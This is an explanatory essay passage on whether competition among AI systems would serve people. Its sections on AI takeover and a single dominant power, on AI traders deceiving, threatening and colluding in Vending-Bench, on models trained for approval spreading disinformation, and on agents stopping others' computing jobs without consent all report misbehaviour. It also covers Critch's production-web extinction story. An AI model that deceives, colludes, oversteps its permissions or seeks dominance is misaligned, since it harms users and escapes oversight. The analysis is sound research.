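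Efficiency doesn't even require trade. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) replaces ownership with strength in the standard model of an exchange economy. People are ranked by strength, and a stronger person can take anything from a weaker one. Each person can consume only a limited amount. The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything they could take from a weaker person or from goods that nobody holds.

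Such an equilibrium always exists. The strongest person takes the bundle they like best from all the goods, the second strongest takes the best bundle from what remains, and so on down the ranks. If each person has a single favorite among the bundles they could take, the result is also efficient. In any other division that made somebody better off and nobody worse off, the strongest person would have to get the same bundle, since any other would be worse for them. That would leave the same goods for everyone else, so the second strongest would also have to get the same bundle. The same reasoning applies down the ranks, so the two divisions must be identical and nobody can be better off.

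With 80 loaves of bread and five people who can each eat 40, the two strongest eat everything and the other three starve. This is efficient, because a loaf for the third person would have to come from one of the first two.

A market can produce the same allocation as a jungle, where the strong take what they want from the weak. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns all the houses but wants only gold, and several merchants each want one house. In a competitive market, the merchants choose houses in order of wealth, whereas in a jungle they would seize them in order of strength. The outcomes are identical if the richer merchants are also the stronger ones. Rubinstein concludes that our judgment of either system depends on what we think of the wealth or power that people start with.

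The weak get something in this model only because the strong eventually have enough. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption, the strongest would take everything. A person can eat only so much bread, but an AI whose goals always benefited from more energy or computers would have no such limit.

The outcome may not even be efficient once people have to produce the goods. In the model, if the strongest person can heat a house equally well with coal or grain, they may burn the grain even when someone else is hungry.

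### Would one system pull ahead?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in blog posts, which were published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

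The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart built tools to help his team build better tools, but the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

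Yudkowsky expected AI to be different because an AI could redesign its own basic architecture, and each improvement would help it find the next. As Hanson understood him, an AI would probably go from far below human ability to far above it in less than a week. Hanson found this speed the hardest part to believe. His later description of the scenario, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), begins with one AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale.

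The faster the leader improves, the more power it gains from a given lead in time. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes his argument and a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

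We can work out how fast progress would have to be for that. Suppose everyone else matches the leader's productivity four months later. If productivity doubles every month, the leader is 2⁴, or 16, times as productive as its followers. To be 10,000 times as productive, it would have to double its productivity about every nine days. A company with ten times the budget would need only a 1,000-fold advantage, which would require doubling every twelve days.

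One reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate the assets of a firm that became economically dominant. Hanson worried that AI projects that announce a plan to take over the world could provoke a harmful conflict even if the plan could never work.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks and shared standards keep competitors close. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again.

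Much of what has happened since 2008 fits Hanson's side of that list. Nearly all leading models share one basic architecture, the transformer, so an improvement that works for one company usually works for others. Training them has taken far more hardware than a small team could assemble in secret. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best public closed ones, and the lead often passes from one company to another.

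The most recent evidence is more favorable to Yudkowsky's view. Progress now comes mostly from better methods, which a company can keep secret, and companies can use their unreleased models to help build the next ones. The feedback loop he described has begun, although people still take part in it and more than one company has such models.

As of late 2026, no small team has overtaken everyone else in a week, and a large company pulling ahead over months seems the more likely danger. The slower pace would give others more time to respond. But the company would start with a much larger share of the world's resources, so it would need a much smaller jump than the one Christiano considered unlikely.

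### The case for a single power

A world with one dominant power would have some advantages. Yudkowsky finds a world of many powers abhorrent, because powers that can attack one another would spend enormous resources on defense, and nobody could stop one of them from torturing the minds it owned. Bostrom adds that a single dominant power, which he calls a singleton, could avoid arms races and other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve.

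A single power also bears more of the harm it causes. Suppose a safety test costs 20 and prevents expected damage of 90, spread over the whole world. A company that would suffer a tenth of the damage avoids a loss of only 9 by running the test, and a rival might overtake it while it waits. A ruler who received a third of the world's income would avoid a loss of 30 and would have no rival.

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) calls this kind of stake an encompassing interest. Olson got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily but suppressed the roving bandits, and most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Roving bandits take what they find and leave, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit such as Feng takes a regular share and protects the rest, because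 he wants something to tax next year.

In the running example, sellers who expected bandits to take all their goods would produce nothing, and the surplus would be zero. A ruler who taxed each unit would set the tax at 40, because a higher tax would reduce sales enough to lower revenue. The tax plus the unit cost of 20 would bring the price to 60. The ruler would collect 1,600 and buyers would gain 800, as under the ordinary monopolist. Olson describes the autocrat's taxes as a monopoly charge on everything, including human labor.

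A stationary bandit still provides too few public goods. A ruler who gets a third of any increase in national income will pay for roads or public order only until the last dollar spent raises that income by three dollars. The same ruler would skip a safety test that cost 50 and prevented damage of 90, because the ruler's share of the prevented loss would be only 30.

Olson also thought that nobody could fully trust an autocrat's promises, since no judge could enforce them. A ruler who expects to lose power within a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year of the taxes on it. If a factory is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to stay twenty years gains more by taxing it than by seizing it (ignoring interest). Subjects therefore had good reason to wish their king a long life. An AI might have less reason than any king to seize assets, because it would not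 have to die or leave power to an heir.

All this assumes that the ruler wants revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximizers. A misaligned AI might not either. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK*, a reader cited Lord Acton's dictum that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Yudkowsky replied that the dictum is about humans and that an AI need not be corruptible. That is fair, but an incorruptible ruler with the wrong goals would pursue them just as reliably as good ones. Yudkowsky himself thought we could not know what a very capable AI wanted without carefully proving it.

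### When the ruler no longer needs the subjects' output

Olson's bandit protects his subjects because he lives off what they produce. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves or subjugate other tribes, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Low output gave those tribes some protection, but it would not protect people from a ruler who wanted the land and energy they use.

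If a person produces 100 a year and needs 40 of it to live, the ruler can collect at most 60. Machines that produced 80 from the same land and energy and needed only 10 for upkeep would leave the ruler 70. The ruler would gain 10 by switching, even though the machines would produce less than the person. If better machines later produced 1,000 after upkeep, the ruler would give up 940 a year by keeping the person.

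A ruler who can take the land does not have to trade for anything, even though both sides could gain from trade. Economists often point out that such gains are possible even when one party is better at everything, but the person here still has at most 60 to offer. Carvalho likewise warns that it could become efficient to replace people even in work where they have a comparative advantage.

Olson wrote that an autocrat with no reason to consider his society's future output becomes a roving bandit. He was thinking of rulers who expected to lose power soon, but the same is true of a ruler who will stay in power forever and has no use for what people produce.

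People might still live well under a ruler who cared about them even slightly, especially if supporting them took only a tiny part of its resources. But their safety would depend entirely on the ruler's goals, which no buyer, rival or court could correct. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing this, along with changes to political institutions. Governments would have to make these changes while the owners of AI still need workers, customers and the protection of the law, because governments might have no way to enforce them later.

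## Whether rivalry between misaligned AI systems serves their users

If a single dominant AI had the wrong goals, no rival could correct it. Several systems with different wrong goals might keep one another in check, much as competition can lead sellers who care only about profit to serve buyers well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a person who can consult several misaligned AI advisers does nearly as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser. But in experiments where AI models learn to win over an audience, the models often become more deceptive, which gives reason to doubt that rivalry between them would serve users.

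### When biases cancel out

In the model, a user has to choose an action a, such as a treatment. The result depends on a state of the world y, such as the patient's illness, which she cannot observe directly. Her payoff is u(a, y). Each of k AI providers has information that she lacks, and gets its own payoff Uᵢ(a, y) from what she does. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to hers:

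|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest error. No single provider has to share the user's goals, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies make one drug each. Each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 30 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, exactly one model gets the 30 points, so the average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 10. On average the biases favor no drug, and the condition holds exactly with c = −10 and ε = 0.

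Now suppose the doctor is about to prescribe drug 1, which is worth 40 points to the patient, because she has not learned from any model that drug 2 is worth 50.

| | Doctor prescribes drug 1 | Doctor learns the truth and prescribes drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit | 40 | 50 |
| Company 1's payoff | 70 | 50 |
| Company 2's payoff | 40 | 80 |
| Company 3's payoff | 40 | 50 |
| Average of the three payoffs | 50 | 60 |

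Companies 2 and 3 would each gain by having their models tell her. Leaving her ignorant is therefore not a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own behavior).

The general proof uses the same idea. Any provider could switch to behaving as a perfectly aligned model would. In equilibrium, each provider's payoff is at least as high as it would be after switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs is too. Apart from the constant c, that average is always within ε of the user's own payoff, so she can be at most 2ε worse off than with the aligned model.

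### Three versions of the result

Averaging the payoffs works only if the user would make the same choice whichever provider switched. Each of the three main theorems ensures this in a different way.

In the first case, the user talks to all the models and makes the best use of what she learns. If she could learn which action is best from a single aligned model, she would take that action no matter which provider she learned it from. She then comes within 2ε of the aligned result in every equilibrium.

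In the second, an aligned model only has to teach her roughly how good each action is. She honestly reports her current estimates in every round and chooses actions at random, favoring those that look better. Her information and the models' must also largely overlap, like two noisy readings of the same temperature. This guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. Even with only two actions, the formula guarantees a loss below a tenth of the payoff scale only after more than a hundred trillion rounds, though far fewer might be enough in practice.

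The third is closest to ordinary competition. The user tests all the models, then uses only the one that would serve her best. Any provider that switched to aligned behavior would win her business, so the 2ε guarantee holds without further assumptions about what she can learn.

### How often a good blend exists

Collina and colleagues also tested whether blends of misaligned models come close to a person's goals. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 reworded versions of a prompt, and used its ratings under the original prompt to represent the user. The best weighted blend had 52 percent less squared error than the best single version. In a similar test with real people's average film ratings, the error fell by 71 to 75 percent. Blends of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any single model did.

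These tests measure average error, but the theorems depend on the largest error. A blend that is almost right about 999 scenarios and badly wrong about one has a small average error but a large ε.

The team then calculated equilibria for small versions of the third game, with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider usually helped a lot. These calculations confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that real AI companies would reach such an equilibrium.

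### Shared biases, side payments and other gaps

Competition cannot remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose each drug company's model has only one bias, which is that it gains 10 points whenever the doctor prescribes any drug instead of rest. The best choice of c leaves ε = 5, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 10 points. If rest is 8 points better for a patient, every provider would lose 2 points by revealing this, so none of them does. AI companies might similarly share an interest in keeping people talking to their products.

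Biases might cancel by chance if every developer aimed at the user's goals and missed randomly and independently. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models this takes if each gets equal weight. With ten actions, ten states and payoffs between 0 and 1, being 95 percent sure that ε is at most 0.1 takes 415 models. Only about four companies compete at the frontier. Better weights might reduce the number of models needed, but mistakes that all models share would not average out.

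The theorems also assume that each provider acts alone. Suppose company 1's bonus is 60 and the other two still get 30. The biases cancel exactly with weights of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. Drug 1 is worth 45 points to the patient and drug 2 is worth 50. If the doctor were told this, company 2 would gain 35 points and company 3 would gain 5, but company 1 would lose 55. If points are worth the same money to everyone, company 1 can pay the others a total worth slightly more than 40 points to keep quiet. Google's payments to Apple, which discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, had a similar effect.

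Even without collusion, providers have to respond to one another for users to benefit. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor has no reason to say anything, since the judge would convict anyway. The defense then does best by presenting all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, and the judge wrongly acquits a third of all defendants. The lawyers' biases cancel exactly, but the judge benefits only if the prosecutor reacts to the defense.

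The user must also know how each model behaves, and that behavior must stay fixed. Collina and colleagues think this assumption fits current models better than agents that keep adapting, because companies train current models at great expense and then deploy them unchanged. A model that behaved well only while the user was testing it could win her business without serving her.

Users also differ from one another. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), shows that a similar guarantee holds for each user if providers can tailor their models to individuals. If every provider must offer everyone the same model, some equilibria leave users with no useful information unless a stronger condition holds. This favors personalization, but the analysis leaves out prices, and a provider that knows its users well can also charge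 each of them more. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which analyzes a single misaligned adviser, calls broad claims about several competing persuaders delicate.

### Training models to win approval

When users cannot tell good advice from bad, they reward whichever model looks best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what models learn from this kind of reward. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught it to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages per task for false or harmful content.

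Training worked, and in the best case a model won 57.5 percent of comparisons with its untrained version. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But harmful content usually increased, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou's main results are that 6.3 percent more sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, 4.9 percent more votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and 7.5 percent more social media engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

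The last figure comes from one model and one training method. Qwen's share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent under the same method, even though it also became more popular. The election figures combine results from two models. The 4.9 percent gain was Llama's, while the Qwen version with 22.3 percent more disinformation gained only 2.4 percent. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024.

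El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. The average changes across both models and both training methods were:

| Type of content | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | +29% | +18% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | +25% | 0% |
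| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior | +22% | −6% |

Misleading pitches and populism increased with both audiences, but the other effects mostly disappeared with the second.

The study always used two rivals, so it tests the effect of training for approval, not of stronger competition. A monopolist that trained its model on how often people bought would also encourage it to exaggerate. The results also don't contradict the theorems. The readers saw only the messages and couldn't check them, so they could not judge the models as the theorems require. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrication.

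### AI traders alone and among rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, typically four AI agents compete for a simulated year, each running a vending machine at the same location and starting with $500. They set prices, order stock and can email or trade with one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs with 13 models. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business, and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception.

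An AI judge, supported by checks against the simulation's records, classified 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. Two judges from other companies classified 11.5 and 10.4 percent as misaligned. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, often about past payments or deliveries.

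Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The main judge audited the reasoning behind 131 of them and found no confirmed intent to deceive, though it could read only summaries of the reasoning. Excluding those 131 claims lowers the share of misaligned emails to 7.5 percent. But agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and had looked at those records within the previous simulated day in 73 percent of cases.

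Dishonesty also seems to spread between agents. The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same agent. Misalignment rates ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent across models and were unrelated to capability. Rates can also change between versions. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped deceptive negotiating tactics, but Claude Fable 5 used them again, for example by falsely telling a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price.

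Twelve of the models had also run a vending business alone. On average they earned $3,076 alone and $1,447 among rivals. Nine of the twelve earned less among rivals, as is normal under competition. The comparison cannot show whether rivalry made the agents less honest, because an agent on its own has no rivals to email.

The emails went to competitors, not customers, and lying to a competitor can help customers. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 finished that round with about $7,000, compared with an average of $11,182 when it ran a business alone.

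### Ratings and warranties

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied deception of customers directly, using ten sellers and ten buyers that all ran on GPT-4o. A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A poor one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Buyers learn a product's true quality only after paying, so a seller that passes off a poor product as good earns $6 instead of the $4 it would earn on a good one, and the buyer loses $4.

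In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit, which a buyer could win by paying $1 to prove the claim false. A seller caught cheating under this warranty lost $2 on the sale. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per unit, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p exceeds a quarter. But a seller's budget covers nine poor products or only four good ones. If the deposits don't come out of that budget, buyers have to challenge more than half of the false claims to make cheating less profitable overall than honest selling.

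| Average over five runs of ten rounds | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The experiment is a fair test of warranties but not of ratings. Prices were fixed, and the buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all. Sellers therefore did not compete for customers, and a bad rating did not reduce their sales. Ratings might work much better in a market where buyers avoid badly rated sellers.

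Lei and colleagues also pressured the sellers with messages about higher fees, debts or a price war. Warranties nearly eliminated cheating when the messages were about fees or debts. Under the threat of a price war, however, sellers passed off an average of 8 poor products as good with warranties and 10 without, a difference too small to mean much over five runs. Fierce price competition might therefore weaken this protection, although the sellers in the experiment could not actually change their prices.

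Warranties also depend on buyers finding out what they bought. The simulated buyers always did, but a patient who follows poor medical advice may never learn that another treatment would have worked better.

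## Whether a population of many AI systems would meet the conditions of perfect competition

The first welfare theorem assumes that buyers know what they are getting, and a warranty fixes the problem when they don't. An economy with millions of AI systems could also fail to meet the theorem's other conditions, and adding more systems would fix only some of these failures.

### Copies that decide alike

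Suppose 80 sellers in the running example can each make one unit at a cost of 20. If one of them halves its output, the price rises from 20 to 20.50 and it earns 0.25. If all 80 halve their output, the price rises to 60 and each earns 20. A human seller has no reason to expect the other 79 to follow. But if the sellers are copies of one AI model, and each expects the others to decide as it does, each is in effect choosing for all 80, and together they act as a single large trader, or atom.

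Copies that treat the price as given will still compete, however alike they are. But they may also share mistakes, which then don't cancel out. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first part shrinks to zero as N grows, so any number of agents is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each trade not explained by the gap between price and true value. About half of a single model's variance in this residual would remain however many models were averaged, so an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

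Other researchers have measured similarity more directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) asked pairs of players to name things such as a city or a letter, and rewarded them for giving different answers.

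| Measure | AI models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong, 71 models (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% by chance |
| Same answer when both are wrong, 349 models (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% by chance |
| Correlation of forecasting errors (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
| Same answer when rewarded for differing, copies of one model (Ballestero and colleagues) | 27% | 3.5% among people |

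Buying models from different companies doesn't make their mistakes independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when their makers and designs differ. They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent we would expect if the firms' choices were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time.

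Models may also be becoming more similar. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.18 for pairs of 2026 models and 0.06 for pairs of 2024 models. But the 2026 sample included more of the leading closed models, which may explain the difference.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions, and two of those six were grading mistakes. Models that are usually right seldom err together, even if their errors are highly correlated. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to choose less similar models by comparing how they write. Among 38 models, the pairs whose text differed most in structure had about half as many shared wrong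 answers in excess of chance as the most similar pairs.

Whether similarity does harm also depends on the market. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model received false commentary that the asset was overvalued, the average pricing error in a market of only models was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

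Prices can also lead similar agents to make different choices. In the freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI shippers chose very similarly on the first day, but whether they continued to do so depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. In finance, prices can instead reinforce similar behavior. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes wealth-management agents that all run the same procedure. Their combined orders move prices, which feed back into each agent's risk check, so a fall in prices can lead to more selling.

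### Agents that buy for people

AI shoppers that compared every offer at almost no cost would bring real markets closer to the theorem's conditions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, weigh this benefit against the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what one wants. An agent's mistakes can leave its owner with the wrong goods, and the mistakes of many agents can distort prices. Hadfield and Koh rule out distorted prices only if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

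Suppose sellers in the running example have 80 units to sell, and every buyer's agent misjudges by 10 what the good is worth to that buyer. If each agent is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate, the price stays at 20. About five buyers who value the good at 20 to 30 miss out, and about five who value it at 10 to 20 buy it by mistake. This costs buyers 50 of their 3,200 gain. If every agent instead overestimates, the price rises to 30 and buyers lose 800 to the sellers. A larger market would make the price more reliable when mistakes are independent, but the same share of buyers would still miss out or buy by mistake.

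A 2024 model by Dai and Koh shows that shared mistakes can occasionally help buyers. In the running example, if every agent wrongly refused to pay more than 40, the lone firm would charge 40 instead of 60, and buyers would gain 1,800 instead of 800.

A larger choice of partners doesn't make up for an AI agent that represents its user inaccurately. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI agents search an unlimited population for a good match on people's behalf. If enough different traits matter, even slightly inaccurate agents find worse matches than people would by meeting just two candidates in person.

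Whoever controls an agent may also bias it deliberately. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect agents run by the dominant internet companies to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They propose agents that users control. This would require wide access to computing power and to models the platforms don't own, as well as common technical standards and regulation.

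Unfaithful machines could do far more damage in production. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines favor making machines, and they multiply if firms cannot perfectly distinguish them from the others. According to Hadfield and Koh's summary, in every stable equilibrium machines then make only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The first welfare theorem therefore fails even though the firms compete and maximize profit.

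The result depends on strong assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that rising costs would slow the machines' reproduction, and that people could control them with better contracts. The model is most useful as a warning that competition selects for whatever reproduces fastest, which may not be what buyers want.

### Competition to produce

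In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition among many AI-run companies could end in human extinction, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His main story is about a "production web":

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon does most of their work.
2. Companies that automate slowly fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
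3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotics trade mostly with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else.
4. People receive cheap goods, so antitrust law, which looks for harm to consumers, finds nothing wrong. In one version, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose influence.
5. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then they are too well defended, and people depend on them too much, for anyone to stop them.

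Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do. He argues that fixing or shutting down one company would not change the ending, because competitive pressure would lead another to take its place.

In economic terms, the last step is an externality, and competition can make externalities worse. Suppose each unit in the running example does 30 of harm to outsiders:

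| | Units | Gain from trade | Harm to outsiders | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | 80 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 |
| One seller, one price | 40 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Best possible output | 50 | 2,750 | 1,500 | 1,250 |

The monopolist does better here only because it produces less. A tax of 30 per unit would lead competing sellers to produce the best possible output.

Paul Christiano objected that Critch's companies must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it could compete just as hard and still give them the proceeds, and it would tell them if it was about to destroy their air supply. He also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. In his example, one owner saves 95 percent of income while others save 99 percent. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's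 share of the economy will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by only about a third.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that consults its board often, until the board tells it to stop because the consultations slow the company down. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but the boards fail to agree on it. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

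Christiano's objection is convincing against the story as Critch tells it, but a company can serve its owners faithfully and still harm everyone else. If a company's shareholders suffer 1 percent of the harm in the example, each unit does them 0.30 of harm, and they will want the company to keep producing at almost any price above 20. Preventing the harm takes a tax, a law or an agreement. Another participant in the debate argued that honest AI advisers would warn the major governments, which are few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to enforce it. Such an agreement seems likely for a visible threat of extinction, but less so for gradual damage like that from climate change.

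### Shared resources and secure property

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how agents that serve different people share something that has no price. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30 percent if they could exchange messages and 7 percent if they could not.

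Larger groups did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 percent in groups of 4 to 10 percent in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so it sometimes moved the budget to more valuable work.

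Groups of four and eight separate agents did better than the single shared agent when an extra agent told them to put the most valuable jobs first. The experiment didn't test a market, because the agents could not buy or sell shares of the budget. In a market, a researcher with an urgent job could have paid others to wait, as long as nobody could stop that job afterward.

Trade always depends on something that prevents taking. Without it, the strong take what they want, as in the jungle model. Suppose an AI system wants something priced at 60 and would be fined 200 if caught stealing it. If it expects a 40 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is 80, so it buys. If it gets better at hiding and the chance falls to 20 percent, the expected fine is 40, so it steals.

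Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems would need property law to keep peace among themselves, and would hesitate to weaken it by robbing humans. This argument has some force if many AI systems own property. But a group can respect its own members' property rights while denying them to others, as settlers in North America did when they took land from the people already living there.

### Wages below subsistence

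Even with secure property, people need something to trade. Standard theory rules out starvation by assuming that everybody could survive without trade. Coles and Hammond, in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop this assumption and study competitive equilibria in which some people don't survive. Such an outcome can still be Pareto efficient, because feeding the people who starve would leave somebody else with less.

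Cheap AI labor could produce such an equilibrium. Suppose a plot of land can either grow food for one person or power ten machines that each do one person's work, and the machines have no other costs. Competing landowners rent each plot to the highest bidder, so the rent rises to the value of ten workers' output. No employer will pay a person more than a machine costs, which is a tenth of that rent, so a day's wage buys at most a tenth of a day's food. Comparative advantage implies that somebody will hire the person at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

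Hanson expects wages to fall this far once machines can do nearly every job, but he doesn't expect everyone to become poor. An economy with such cheap labor would grow very fast, so people who owned even a small part of it could become rich. In the example, owning one plot is enough to survive. Hanson has also suggested that people buy insurance that pays out if machines take most jobs. Governments could also tax rents and redistribute the money. With 1,000 plots and 50 people, a 5 percent tax would feed all 50.

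In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question whether such protections would last. Like Carvalho, they argue that people would lose influence once nobody needed their labor. The government would no longer depend on taxing their wages, and the owners of machines could use their wealth to influence laws on property and taxes.

Norway's government gets much of its revenue from oil and gas and still shares the wealth widely, which is evidence that a government can serve its citizens without depending on them for all of its revenue. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies heavily on taxing workers. The example is therefore a reason to settle questions of ownership and redistribution before wages fall.

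### Whose welfare counts

The first welfare theorem takes for granted that we know whose welfare matters. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates it for an economy in which AI systems may act for people or for themselves. Before trade begins, somebody must classify each AI system:

- A tool makes no choices of its own, and its welfare doesn't count.
- A delegate chooses on behalf of a person, and only that person's welfare counts.
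- An agent counts because it directs its own economic life.
- A welfare subject counts on moral grounds, for example because it can suffer.

People always count. The theorem then has seven conditions. First, the classification of who counts must be settled in advance. Second, every right that matters to people's independence must have a price, an assigned owner or legal protection. Third, each delegate must want what its owner wants, or the price system must include a charge that corrects its choices. Fourth, any manipulation of another's beliefs or preferences must be compensated or regulated. Fifth, buyers must be able to verify a good's quality, origin and legal liability, and prices must reflect them. Sixth, everyone must take prices as given. Seventh, there must always be some small change that each participant who counts would prefer.

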